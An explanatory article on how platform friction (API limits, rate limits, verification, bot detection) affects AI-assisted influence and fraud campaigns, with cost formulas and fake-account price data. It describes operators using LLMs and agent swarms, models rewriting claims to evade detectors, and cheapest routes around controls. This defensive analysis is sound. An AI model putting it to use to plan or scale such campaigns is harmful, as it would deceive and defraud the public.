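# Platform friction as a defence against AI-run influence and fraud campaigns

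## What an automated campaign needs, and what platforms put in its way

Platform friction is any cost, delay or check that an online platform places between a user and an action such as signing up, posting or messaging. Examples include a text-message code at sign-up and a cap on how many strangers an account may contact in a day. Platforms hope friction will limit abuses such as influence operations (covert, organised attempts to shift opinion or debate) and fraud. Both used to take a lot of human writing. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of that writing for very little money. AI agents, programs in which a model decides and carries out a series of actions, such as using a web browser, can also do some of the clicking.

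A campaign still has to go through a platform to reach anyone. It needs accounts, a way to operate them, content, a way to distribute it, an audience that notices it, and a payoff.

### An influence campaign from start to finish

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The model refused. At the end of October the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

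The operators began with accounts on X, Blogspot, YouTube and the Japanese art site Pixiv, many of them dating from late October. The accounts posted memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right ties and complaints about American tariffs, under a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". One Pixiv user had labelled four of five cartoons as AI-generated. To spread the posts, the operators relied on the hashtag and, according to the status report, asked Japanese influencers for help. The campaign failed to reach many people. OpenAI's investigators found no YouTube video with more than four views, the tweets typically drew no engagement, and the best-performing Pixiv meme had 108 views. The campaign aimed to change Japanese opinion, and nothing suggests that it did.

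The user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. The takedowns may not have caused the failure, because the accounts were new and might have reached nobody anyway. The investigators also could not count posts that platforms had already deleted. Still, the user's figures for the wider effort, which claimed 300 human operators in a single province, are just as poor. One update recorded over 50,000 posts across more than 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or about three in a thousand, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

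A Russian case from the same investigators comes closer to separating the effect of a post's content from that of the account's existing audience. A ChatGPT user with links to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, produced seven tweets from one prompt, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The most-seen tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-seen got 57 views on an account with 827. The sample is small and the wording differed, but all six tweets came from the same prompt at the same time, and a gap that large is hard to explain except by the audience each account already had.

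Operators seem to plan for platform friction. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team that used ChatGPT to produce comments, images and invented American personas, and to write code that automated logins and managed interactions across several platforms. The team was probably at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. Its planning documents focused on keeping accounts running, with backups in reserve, and on buying Facebook ads alongside ordinary posts. The campaign still gained little authentic engagement.

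### A scam campaign from start to finish

The scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait" very likely ran from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write promotions for a fictitious dating and escort service, then ran them as paid social media ads, choosing keywords such as "golf" and "yachts" to find Indonesian men with expensive tastes. The ads linked to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent each target to the messaging app Telegram. There, targets received both automated replies and messages that human operators had drafted with ChatGPT. A "mentor" pressed the target to complete a series of "tasks", each requiring a larger payment by bank transfer or digital wallet. After a final demand, which the scammers called the "kill", they blocked him. The scammers' messages suggest that they handled hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI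 could not verify these figures.

The social media company could see only an advertiser, some ads and a link. Once the operation moved to Telegram, the company could no longer see it, and the money went through banks and wallets.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest picture of the labour inside such businesses. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders from Southeast Asian compounds that specialise in romance-baiting, a scam in which the operator builds an online relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Workers, many of them victims of trafficking, open profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100 each, send messages in bulk and drop the unpromising replies. They coax the remaining targets onto encrypted apps, where the original platform's safeguards no longer apply. In one Myanmar division of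 about 300 people, 87% of staff did only this contact and trust-building work, most of it scripted text. The other 13% handled management, technology, laundering and taking the victims' money. Syndicates reserve that last task for senior staff because one mistake can waste weeks of grooming.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported that their operations used ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a scam run by AI from end to end. The main obstacle to full automation was that trafficked labour still cost less than model access, and this obstacle shrinks as model prices fall.

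Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, one a person and the other an LLM agent, without knowing that either was a machine. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% of them and the human with 18%. The volunteers came from university circles, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending money. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect conversation to be what holds a scam back.

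### Cheap text, expensive reach

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, lists many tasks that models now do cheaply, including fabricating articles, rewriting claims to get past detectors, translating, tailoring a story to an audience, simulating personas and generating comments. But according to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), a study of social media manipulation, many campaigns still rely on human operators to select, edit and post what the AI drafts in bulk.

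The parts of a campaign that AI has not made cheap are mostly those other than the text: accounts that last, followers, ad placements, and a way to receive and launder money. If that is right, defenders should concentrate on the spread of content. This idea comes mainly from two 2023 sources.

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) identified four things a propagandist needs: a capable model to exist, access to that model, infrastructure for spreading its output, and an audience open to influence. Defenders can intervene at four corresponding stages: model construction, model access, content dissemination and belief formation. Goldstein and colleagues assessed measures at every stage for technical feasibility, social feasibility, downside risk and impact, but deliberately did not sort them into good and bad.

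Goldstein and colleagues' analysis does show why the model-access stage is a weak place to stop a campaign. Restrictions on who may use a model work only if enough developers adopt them, and each developer has a commercial reason not to. The restrictions also stop mattering once a freely available model is good enough for propaganda, which, on their simple cost comparison, does not require a very good model. The Takaichi campaign supports this. ChatGPT's refusal did not stop it, and the user's reports described teams running Chinese open-weights models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. Goldstein and colleagues were more hopeful about dissemination, though only in general terms, suggesting that the measures most likely to slow AI-written propaganda may be the ones that work against any propaganda.

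A few months later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the stronger claim in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that getting disinformation into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that generative AI doesn't lower that cost. In their summary, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they wrote that "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it". Their main example was a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market. The image was crude, and an old photograph would have worked. The image spread because of a blue check mark, which Twitter had begun to sell cheaply, and reposts from verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers.

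The argument has held up well for influence operations of the kind OpenAI describes, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that running accounts is part of distribution. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote before agents could do much of it, and *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation study of influence campaigns, describes swarms of agents that have memory, tools and platform accounts and maintain stable identities. If agents make credible accounts cheap to build, then AI does lower the cost of distribution, and the premise needs checking again. A reader of the summary raised the second, related weakness, objecting that one-to-one personalisation is a new capability as well as a saving.

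Fraud is the other weak point in this defence. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded this for voice-cloning scams, which can do harm without scale or wide distribution. In one case, an employee transferred €220,000 after a call that seemed to come from the boss. A scammer may make good money from 108 conversations, a number that would be a failure for a propagandist counting views.

### The four controls

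Platforms seldom have a single rule about bots. Stricklin (2020), in *Social Media Bots*, reviewed the policies of six American platforms for the research organisation CNA and found the relevant rules spread across four overlapping headings: automation, fake accounts and misrepresentation, spam, and artificial amplification. Platforms also have mixed motives for enforcing these rules. Bots can make up a large share of the monthly users that a company reports to its shareholders, which discourages enforcement, but public pressure since the 2016 US election has encouraged it. In practice, platforms rely on four controls to enforce the rules.

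**API access policy.** An API, or application programming interface, is the official channel through which software reads from or posts to a platform. The platform decides who may use it, for what purpose and at what price. API closure means ending, restricting or charging for that access. Most people notice it only when a scheduling tool or third-party app stops working. The policy applies only to software that uses the API, so it does not affect a program that operates the ordinary website through a browser, or a hired worker with a phone.

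**Rate limits.** A rate limit caps how many actions an account, device or program may take in a given time. Ordinary users who reach it see a message to try again later. A campaign that wants to make V posts a day under a cap of r posts per account needs at least V/r accounts. The cap therefore adds expense in proportion to the price of an account, and only if the campaign would otherwise post more per account than real people do. Operators of a Facebook campaign about a criminal case in Argentina, another of OpenAI's examples, had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account. A cap low enough to restrict them would also block many talkative real users. The Chinese unit's 50,000 posts come to about 250 per platform if spread evenly. A scammer who spends a week chatting with one victim sends no more messages than an attentive friend would.

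**Account verification** ties an account to a phone number, payment, identity document or live person. Users may have to enter a texted code, buy a badge, photograph a passport or record a video selfie. Goldstein and colleagues thought such checks could help break up fully automated set-ups, where a bot posts a model's text with nobody involved. They expected the checks to do much less against a well-funded operation, which can buy SIM cards and hire people to pass them. They also listed drawbacks for other users, above all the loss of anonymity for people with good reasons to want it, and warned that passing a check might make an account more persuasive. The Pentagon hoax is an example of that last danger, where the badge proved little more than a payment.

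Platforms use **behavioural bot detection** to judge whether an account or visitor is automated from what it does, whatever it claims to be. The evidence includes the timing of its actions and the pattern of its connections to other accounts, usually alongside profile details and the text itself. Most users never notice these checks, but a few meet a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs), a pause while the site checks their browser, or a locked account. Detection gets harder as models improve, because automated accounts then behave more like people. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers, describes a lopsided contest in which an attacker can change the content and try again at almost no cost, while the platform pays for every check and loses its users' trust with each false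 positive (a real person or permitted bot wrongly flagged).

### Bots, fake accounts and real people

A bot is an account that software operates, whether or not it is honest, though people often use the word for any suspicious account. A fake account misrepresents who is behind it, and either software or a person may run it. A human-run coordinated account is run by a person who follows central instructions, sometimes under a real name. Meta's term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" covers groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are, whether software or people run them. A permitted bot runs with the platform's consent, such as a customer-service assistant, an automated news alert, or the Twitter account that used an early language model to parody the comedian dril.

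| Account type | Who operates it | Where friction can bite | Where it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Software | API policy, rate limits, behavioural detection | Verification, if a person passes the check once on its behalf |
| Fake account | Software or a person | Verification | Behavioural detection, if a person does the typing |
| Human-run coordinated account | A person under direction | Detection that compares many accounts at once | Verification, if the person is who they say they are |
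| Permitted bot | Software, with consent | All four, usually by mistake or as a side effect | Not applicable |

The compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed ran fake accounts by hand, so even a perfect bot detector would not have flagged them. The hardest case may be what *IO Factory* calls cyborg propaganda, in which real people lend their own accounts to centrally shaped AI content. These accounts have a genuine history and post at a human pace. Closing an API affects permitted bots first, because their owners are the ones who applied for access.

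### Less harm, or another route

A control can work as intended without reducing the total amount of influence and fraud activity. An operator who loses API access may switch to a browser, hired typists or a platform with laxer rules, which is called displacement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes side by side, sometimes blending them, so losing one would not necessarily have stopped the others. Friction reduces the total only when it affects a chokepoint, a step that a campaign needs and cannot easily replace.

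Higher account prices will probably affect influence and fraud differently. A $100 identity is a small expense for a scammer whose victims lose thousands, and the scammer will keep buying identities as long as they bring in enough victims. An influence operation earns little or nothing per viewer and depends on a sponsor's budget (up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious African project that the Rybar user sketched), so a higher price should mean fewer accounts, unless the sponsor is a state willing to cover the expense. A fall in fake accounts or automated posts on one platform could mean either that a campaign shrank or that it moved elsewhere, so the question for each control, and for influence and fraud separately, is which of the two happened.

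## What cost models say about when friction works

The idea of a chokepoint draws heavily on research into email spam. Around 2010, most commercial anti-spam products targeted delivery by filtering messages or blocking the machines that sent them, but spam kept arriving. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They gathered nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, followed them to shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders.

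A single sale could involve many suppliers. In one order for pills, a network of hijacked computers sent the email advertising them. The shop used a Russian registrar for its web address, a name server in China, a website hosted in Brazil and a payment page hosted in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the card payment, and the pills arrived from Chennai ten days later.

Levchenko and colleagues measured the harm to spammers of losing a supplier as the cost of replacing it plus the sales lost in the meantime. On that measure, losing a supplier with a large market share may do little harm. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the web addresses in the spam, but a new address could cost under a dollar from another registrar. Just 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind more than 80% of the spam, but thousands of hosting firms and millions of hijacked computers could have replaced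 them. Banks were much harder to replace. Three handled payment for over 95% of the goods, few others would knowingly take such customers, and opening a new merchant account took days or weeks. Savage (2013), a co-author of the study, later defined a bottleneck as the resource with the largest effect on profit and the highest switching cost.

The study only predicted that pressure on banks would work. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules and brand owners began reporting the shops' merchant accounts. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured the result across 40 of the programs that ran such shops. When a merchant account fell out of use without a complaint, the program's next sale went through another account at the same bank 36% of the time and failed 18% of the time. After a complaint, the next sale stayed with the same bank 11% of the time, moved to a different bank 69%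 of the time and failed 21% of the time.

Complaints mostly moved the business to new banks, and failures hardly rose. Moving was expensive, though, since a bank could keep more than $1 million of a departing merchant's takings. Sellers of pirated software did far worse than average. Brand owners went after every software program and followed each one to its new bank, 6 of 16 next sales failed, and the card-funded trade nearly collapsed. Complaints about pharmacies were patchier and the trade was more lucrative, and only 4 of 32 next sales failed. The pressure still hurt pharmacies, because some began demanding identity documents to screen out undercover buyers. One person paid to bring in customers reported that only about 10% of orders were still going through.

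Sellers also found new suppliers. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) described rogue payment firms that had sprung up to serve counterfeit shops and had become essential to their profits. Pressure on a chokepoint works as long as it also covers the substitutes, but it gives others a reason to start selling new ones, so it can become less effective over time.

### What AI takes out of the bill

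An influence operation may sell nothing and have no merchant account to close, so it is more useful to examine its expenses. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models one of these expenses, the cost of writing posts. It uses job adverts and press reports about Russian operations to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average cost of $0.44 a post. A language model at 2023 prices could write a short post for between $0.0006 and $0.024.

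Musser thought that most operators would not let a model post unsupervised, so he also estimated the cost of having a person check each draft. If a person can check drafts α times as fast as they could write posts, and a share p of the drafts are usable, the checker must read an average of 1/p drafts to find one usable post. Using the model is therefore cheaper than having a person write the posts roughly when α is greater than 1/p. Musser let α range from 2 to 10 and found that, on average, a model starts to save money once a quarter of its drafts are usable. If three-quarters are usable, a campaign of ten million posts saves about $3 million, or two-thirds of its writing costs. That estimate has a wide range ($430,000 to $9.4 million) because the wages come from a few reports on one country and the values of α from studies of programmers.

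The cost model also covers what happens when an AI developer monitors its users and closes the accounts of propagandists. After each closure, the operator needs between half an hour and two hours of someone's time to open a new account. If the only alternative is human writers, a developer with about a 4% chance of catching each output can make its model not worth using. If the operator can instead download an open model that performs 90% as well, the best possible monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, because past that point the operator switches models.

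Musser left out the cost of social media accounts, reasoning that an established propaganda outlet already has them, but noted that keeping up a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content.

### The cost of a view

A simple formula puts accounts back in. Suppose an account costs a dollars to buy or create and survives L days. If it posts r times a day and v real people see each post, it collects L·r·v views in its lifetime. Writing each post costs g dollars. Then

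cost per view = a/(L·r·v) + g/v

Verification raises a, behavioural detection lowers L, and rate limits lower r. The formula has no separate variable for API closure, but closure makes each automated post more expensive to publish, which amounts to a higher g. The account part of the formula resembles Musser's monitoring penalty, with a as the cost of getting caught and 1/(L·r) as the chance of getting caught on any one post.

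The numbers here are illustrative. Researchers have measured account prices from sellers' listings and survival times in audits of live platforms, and the real values vary. If an account costs $0.50, lasts 30 days and posts five times a day to 20 real viewers each time, it collects 3,000 views. With AI text at $0.001 a post, each view costs about $0.0002, and accounts make up 77% of that. With human writers at $0.50 a post, close to Musser's average, each view costs $0.025, and accounts make up less than 1%. AI has moved the main cost from writers to accounts, which platforms control.

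That shift depends on nobody reading the posts before they go out. In Musser's case where three-quarters of drafts are usable, a checked post still costs about $0.14, almost all of it labour. At that price, accounts make up only about 2% of the cost of a view in the formula. Accounts cost more than content only when a post costs less than a third of a cent, which is too little to pay anyone to read most of the posts. Where people check the AI's drafts, wages are the main expense, and raising the price of accounts would matter less than the example suggests. Campaigns that use AI agents to check posts would be closer to the example.

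*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when it priced an attack on Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. In the most vulnerable cases, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could get a poor note displayed. Raters must verify a phone number, so the paper priced each account at $3 a month, the cost of a cheap prepaid plan. Ten accounts came to $30 a month, while the labour of casting ten ratings came to $0.50, even at California's minimum wage.

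They then considered which of these costs X could raise. Stricter identity checks would make accounts more expensive but would also shut out genuine volunteers. CAPTCHAs would raise the cost of each vote but slow down notes that ought to appear quickly. They preferred to check each note's score against ratings from a random sample of volunteers. If the sample is 1% of raters, an attacker needs a hundred times as many accounts, which raises the cost from $30 to about $3,000. X has adopted a version of this. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they have a stake in its looking robust. The estimate also covers only one note, and an attacker could spread the cost by reusing accounts, at some risk from X's checks for groups that rate together. Still, the idea could be useful elsewhere because it reduces what each fake account can achieve without requiring anything more from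 honest users.

### The same controls against a scam and a state

Suppose a scam earns $0.01 for every view and a state has a fixed $100,000 to spend on views. The table applies the same illustrative numbers to both.

| Case | Cost per view | Scam earning $0.01 a view | Views for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers, no added friction | $0.025 | Loses money | 4 million |
| AI text, no added friction | $0.0002 | Profitable | 460 million |
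| AI text, one post a day | $0.0009 | Profitable | 113 million |
| AI text, accounts cost $5 | $0.0017 | Profitable | 58 million |
| AI text, accounts last one day | $0.005 | Profitable | 20 million |
| AI text, $5 accounts that last one day | $0.05 | Loses money | 2 million |

The scam makes money only if a view costs less than a cent. Making accounts ten times as expensive cuts the margin but leaves the scam profitable, and so does removing accounts after a day instead of a month. Only doing both makes it lose money. The effects multiply because the formula divides the price of an account (a) by its lifetime (L), so accounts that are ten times as expensive and last a thirtieth as long make the account part of the cost 300 times as large. The scammer can afford nearly $30 for an account that lasts a month but only about $1 for one that lasts a day.

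Each control on its own cuts the state's views by at least three-quarters, and verification and detection together cut them from about 460 million to 2 million. A control that seems to fail against fraud because every scam keeps running could therefore still shrink influence operations a great deal. Friction also reduces views more when a campaign runs on AI. With human writers, the same two controls would cut the state's views only from about 4 million to 1.3 million.

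The baseline of 460 million views is almost certainly too high. To reach it, the state would need about 154,000 accounts and 23 million posts, and a network that size is unlikely to last as long as a small one. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a paper on detecting fraud rings, notes that anyone running thousands of accounts has to automate them, and that automation leaves similar traces on all of them. So L should shrink as a campaign grows, but the formula doesn't account for this.

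One cent a view is also a guess, and real payoffs can be far lower or far higher. In *The Economics of Spam*, Schneier quotes researchers who infiltrated a spam network and saw almost 350 million emails produce 28 sales worth $2,731.88, less than a thousandth of a cent per email. In *Give and Take*, Liu, Kappos and colleagues (2024) studied fake cryptocurrency giveaways, in which scammers promise to double any coins a victim sends. Over 26 weeks they found 2,069 such livestreams on YouTube and traced about $1.93 million in payments from 399 senders. About 4 in every 100,000 views produced a victim, which implies around ten million views and roughly $0.19 a view. At that rate, the scam would still make money if each account cost $5 and lasted a day.

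Liu and colleagues counted only payments made during a stream or within eight hours of its end; counting every payment to the same addresses gives $4.7 million. Twenty payments made up half the money they counted, so most streams probably earned little despite the average. But a scam that relies on a few very large payments can absorb many losses between them, so it is hard to make unprofitable by raising its costs.

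### How much friction honest users can stand

In theory, a platform can always add enough friction to make abuse unprofitable, but honest users face the same friction. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) examined this problem for a proposal to require some computing time for every email sent. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run and that spammers had once been able to charge 0.1 cents an email. To make spam unprofitable at that price, each email would have to take about 43 seconds of computing, which would limit a machine to 2,000 emails a day.

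An ordinary machine sent about 60 emails a day, well below the limit. Laurie and Clayton allowed for spammers buying computers four times as fast as those ordinary people own, which leaves room for only about eight times normal use. If spammers used hijacked computers, the limit would have to fall to about 250 emails a day, about four times normal use. Honest senders vary a lot in how much email they send, and records from a large British internet provider showed that limits this tight would stop a significant number of them from sending as much as they did.

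A charge at sign-up separates honest users from campaigns better than a charge per message, provided the platform also finds fake accounts quickly. An honest user who pays $5 once and keeps the account for five years pays about a quarter of a cent a day. A campaign that loses each account after a day pays $5 a day per account. But an honest user whom the platform removes by mistake has to pay again and may lose years of contacts. Removing fake accounts faster and fewer honest ones by mistake therefore matters at least as much as a higher price.

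Some burden on honest users may still be worth accepting. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. If the costs fall in proportion to the revenue, each dollar of lost spam revenue saves other people about $100. Spam is an extreme case because nearly everyone receives it and hardly anyone buys. The ratio would be much lower for a scam that takes thousands of dollars from each victim.

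### Ways around the price

Rao and Reiley also warned that proposals to stop spam may ignore spammers' ability to adapt. The formula has the same fault because it prices only one route. A campaign with several routes will take the cheapest, so friction on one route can raise its costs only up to the price of the next cheapest.

In the example, verification and detection together raise the cost of a view on an ordinary post to five cents, so the campaign would buy ads instead. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) puts YouTube ads at $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, or about 0.3 to 0.8 cents each. At those prices, the state's $100,000 would buy between 12 and 37 million views, and the scam that earns a cent a view would be profitable again. The state would still lose more than 90% of its original views, so switching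 to ads weakens the friction without cancelling it. But once campaigns switch, the controls that matter are the checks on advertisers. The Cambodian "Date Bait" scam found its victims through ads, and the Chinese team with plans for American audiences intended to buy them too.

Hijacked accounts get around sign-up checks because the rightful owner has already passed them, and they come with followers. The channels behind the crypto giveaways had a median of 16,800 subscribers, and the largest had 19 million and was probably stolen. Each channel earned the scammers about $1,200 on average, so adding a few dollars to the price of a new account would have made no difference to them. They averaged only 1.3 scam streams per channel, so they didn't depend on keeping a channel for long either. Better protection for existing accounts would raise the cost of stealing one, which is the relevant cost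 for these scams.

For campaigns that start from new accounts, the formula probably understates the effect of quick removal. It uses 20 viewers per post from the first day, but real accounts build an audience slowly. Suppose viewers per post instead rise steadily from zero to 40 over the 30 days, which keeps the average at about 20. An account removed after one day would then have had fewer than one viewer per post, and each view would cost about $0.15 instead of $0.005. On that assumption, early detection alone would make the one-cent scam unprofitable. Aged and stolen accounts would also be worth much more to campaigns.

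### Views that persuade nobody, and conversations that pay

A scammer can tell what views were worth from the money they bring in, but an influence operation can only use views as a proxy for changed minds. Chen and colleagues separate receiving a message from accepting it, and argue that most research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, among participants paid to give the message their attention. In two experiments with more than 10,000 participants, they compared a chatbot with persuasive videos (a three-minute appeal in one experiment and real campaign adverts in the other). The chatbot changed opinions about as much as the videos did.

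Including the cost of getting a voter's attention, persuading one voter with a chatbot cost an estimated $48 to $74, compared with about $100 using ordinary campaign methods. The conversation itself cost only about five cents in computing. Nearly all the expense was in getting a voter to start one, and campaigns could reach large numbers of voters much more easily with ads.

The $100 figure gives a way to judge the state's 460 million views. At $0.0002 per view, cheap posting would match advertising on cost if it changed one mind in every 460,000 viewers. After verification and detection have both taken effect, it would have to change one in 2,000. Chen and colleagues did not test posts from fake accounts, so the true rate is unknown. For many campaigns it could be close to zero, in which case cutting their views by 99% wastes the sponsor's money but protects almost nobody. Some sponsors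 may also have aims other than persuasion, such as crowding out a topic, and then the number of posts matters more than whether they change anyone's mind.

In fraud, a few conversations can be worth more than any amount of posting. The giveaway victims sent an average of about $4,800 each, enough to buy 48 of the $100 identities that Gressel and colleagues describe. The formula is of little use for such a scam, because the scam's success isn't measured in views. Rate limits and more expensive accounts barely affect it, but detection could, if it removes the account before the target moves to an encrypted app.

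Unlike influence operations, fraud campaigns have to spend money on getting their proceeds out. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* describes organised fraud as a business that needs a high return, and argues that every extra merchant account, bank card or money mule (a person who passes on stolen funds) requires its own investment. Buying in bulk does not make these much cheaper, so they stay scarce even when text and accounts are cheap, much as the three banks did for spam. Liu and colleagues point to a similar weak spot in crypto giveaway scams. At least 58% of payments came from centralised exchanges, the companies through which most people buy and hold cryptocurrency, and victims who know little about cryptocurrency are unlikely to switch to another method at a scammer's request. An exchange could block payments to a known scam address, but someone would have to identify the address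 and tell the exchange in time.

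## What fake accounts cost to buy

The $0.50 account price in the cost formula was illustrative. Real prices are easy to find because sellers advertise them. Most large platforms text a code to a phone number when someone signs up. Sellers keep thousands of phone numbers, receive these codes and pass them on for a fee, so the customer gets a verified account. Researchers can use the sellers' price lists as a rough measure, in dollars, of the friction phone verification adds.

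### A daily index of prices

The broadest measurement comes from a team at the University of Cambridge. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) analyses a year of prices from the team's Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. According to the index's *Methodology*, the team found seventeen sellers and chose five of the ten with the most web traffic. Every day a program collects the price of verifying one account, and the number of verifications for sale, for each combination of platform and country. At its launch in July 2024 the index covered 198 countries and regions and 546 platforms, including social media, marketplaces, online banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and cloud computing services.

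The averages give more weight to numbers that sellers hold in large stock, so they mostly reflect the prices a bulk buyer would see. They may also lean towards the cheap end of the market, because the team needed sellers whose data anyone could collect and so left out a large, more expensive seller that hid its prices behind a login. The team also kept one seller it suspected of selling virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognise and block.

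The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which the University of Cambridge published alongside the study.

| What the average covers | Price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japanese numbers, all platforms | $4.93 |
| Australian numbers, all platforms | $3.24 |
| US numbers, all platforms | $0.26 |
| UK numbers, all platforms | $0.10 |
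| Russian numbers, all platforms | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 |
| Amazon, all countries | $0.12 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn, all countries | $0.11 |
| X and Instagram, all countries | $0.10 |
| Meta, all countries | $0.08 |

The price for Meta presumably refers to Facebook, since Instagram, which Meta also owns, has its own entry. At 8 cents each, codes for 10,000 accounts would cost $800.

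Dek and his co-authors attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification to buy one. But those prices do little to protect Japanese or Australian users of Facebook. Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, pointed out that an account registered in Russia can post about American elections and most readers will never know. On platforms like Facebook, a campaign can therefore buy accounts from whichever country is cheapest. The team suggested that platforms label each account with its country of origin, as X recently began to do, but added that such labels can be circumvented and that many of the sellers they studied offer this as a service.

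### Messaging apps and elections

Fake accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram cost about ten times as much as those on X or Instagram. The price of SIM cards can't explain the gap, because one card can serve hundreds of platforms. The gap is also large within a single country. The Jerusalem Post reported that the team's dashboard showed a US number at about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Roozenbeek told reporters that messaging apps might vet sign-ups more strictly, and called X "quite lax compared to others". WhatsApp responded that it screens users with technical and behavioural signals as well as phone numbers.

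The second explanation is that messaging apps show an account's phone number. A stranger with a foreign number looks suspicious, so anyone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number, even if foreign ones are cheaper. The Cambridge team tested this idea by tracking prices on eight platforms over the 30 days before 61 national elections between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. The team found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, where accounts from any country will do. They took this pattern as a sign that influence operations were buying local accounts before the vote.

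Higher demand would explain the pattern, and the lack of any effect on Facebook and Instagram makes a coincidence less likely. But prices would also rise if WhatsApp and Telegram screened new accounts more strictly before elections, because sellers' costs would go up. Sales figures could distinguish the two explanations, since sales would rise with higher demand and fall with stricter screening, but the index records stock, not sales. Prices also can't show whether the buyers were foreign governments, local parties or scammers taking advantage of a busy season.

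A 15% rise in the average price of a fake WhatsApp account adds only about 15 cents, or $1,500 for 10,000 accounts. The finding is more useful as a possible early warning of influence operations than as evidence of an obstacle to them.

### What happened to prices when platforms pushed back

The Cambridge index allows comparisons between countries and platforms, but the published analysis does not isolate the effect of a change in a platform's defences. Two older studies do, and in both the researchers bought accounts and recorded sellers' prices.

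For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, with Twitter's permission, between June 2012 and April 2013. The median price was $0.04 per account. Prices hardly moved over the period, and sellers filled 70% of orders within a day. Accounts with a confirmed email address averaged $47 per thousand, 56% more than the $30 for accounts without one, a difference of less than $0.02 per account. Twitter did not require a phone number at the time, but sellers advertised Facebook accounts at $0.10 each without phone verification and $0.45 to $1.50 with it. The researchers did not have permission to buy Facebook accounts, so they could not check that those offers were genuine.

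The researchers then used the accounts they had bought to train a program that recognised the sellers' registration patterns. Twitter used it to suspend an estimated 95% of the accounts the 27 sellers had registered, several million in total. The program made very few mistakes. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and 93% of those requests came from fraudulent accounts.

The suspension was one of the strongest actions any platform has taken against this market. Right after it, Thomas and colleagues ordered another 14,067 accounts from ten sellers, and 90% arrived already suspended. Sellers usually replaced suspended accounts within 48 hours, but one explained that every seller had lost their stock at once. The asking price barely changed, but at 4 cents an account, a working account now cost about 40 cents. Two weeks later, 54% of a new batch arrived suspended, which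 lowered the cost of a working account to about 9 cents.

The advertised price was more informative in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a 2014 study of Google accounts by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues. They tracked 14 sellers of phone-verified accounts and bought 2,217 accounts from seven of them, at $85 to $500 per thousand. All the accounts worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month. More expensive accounts tended to last longer.

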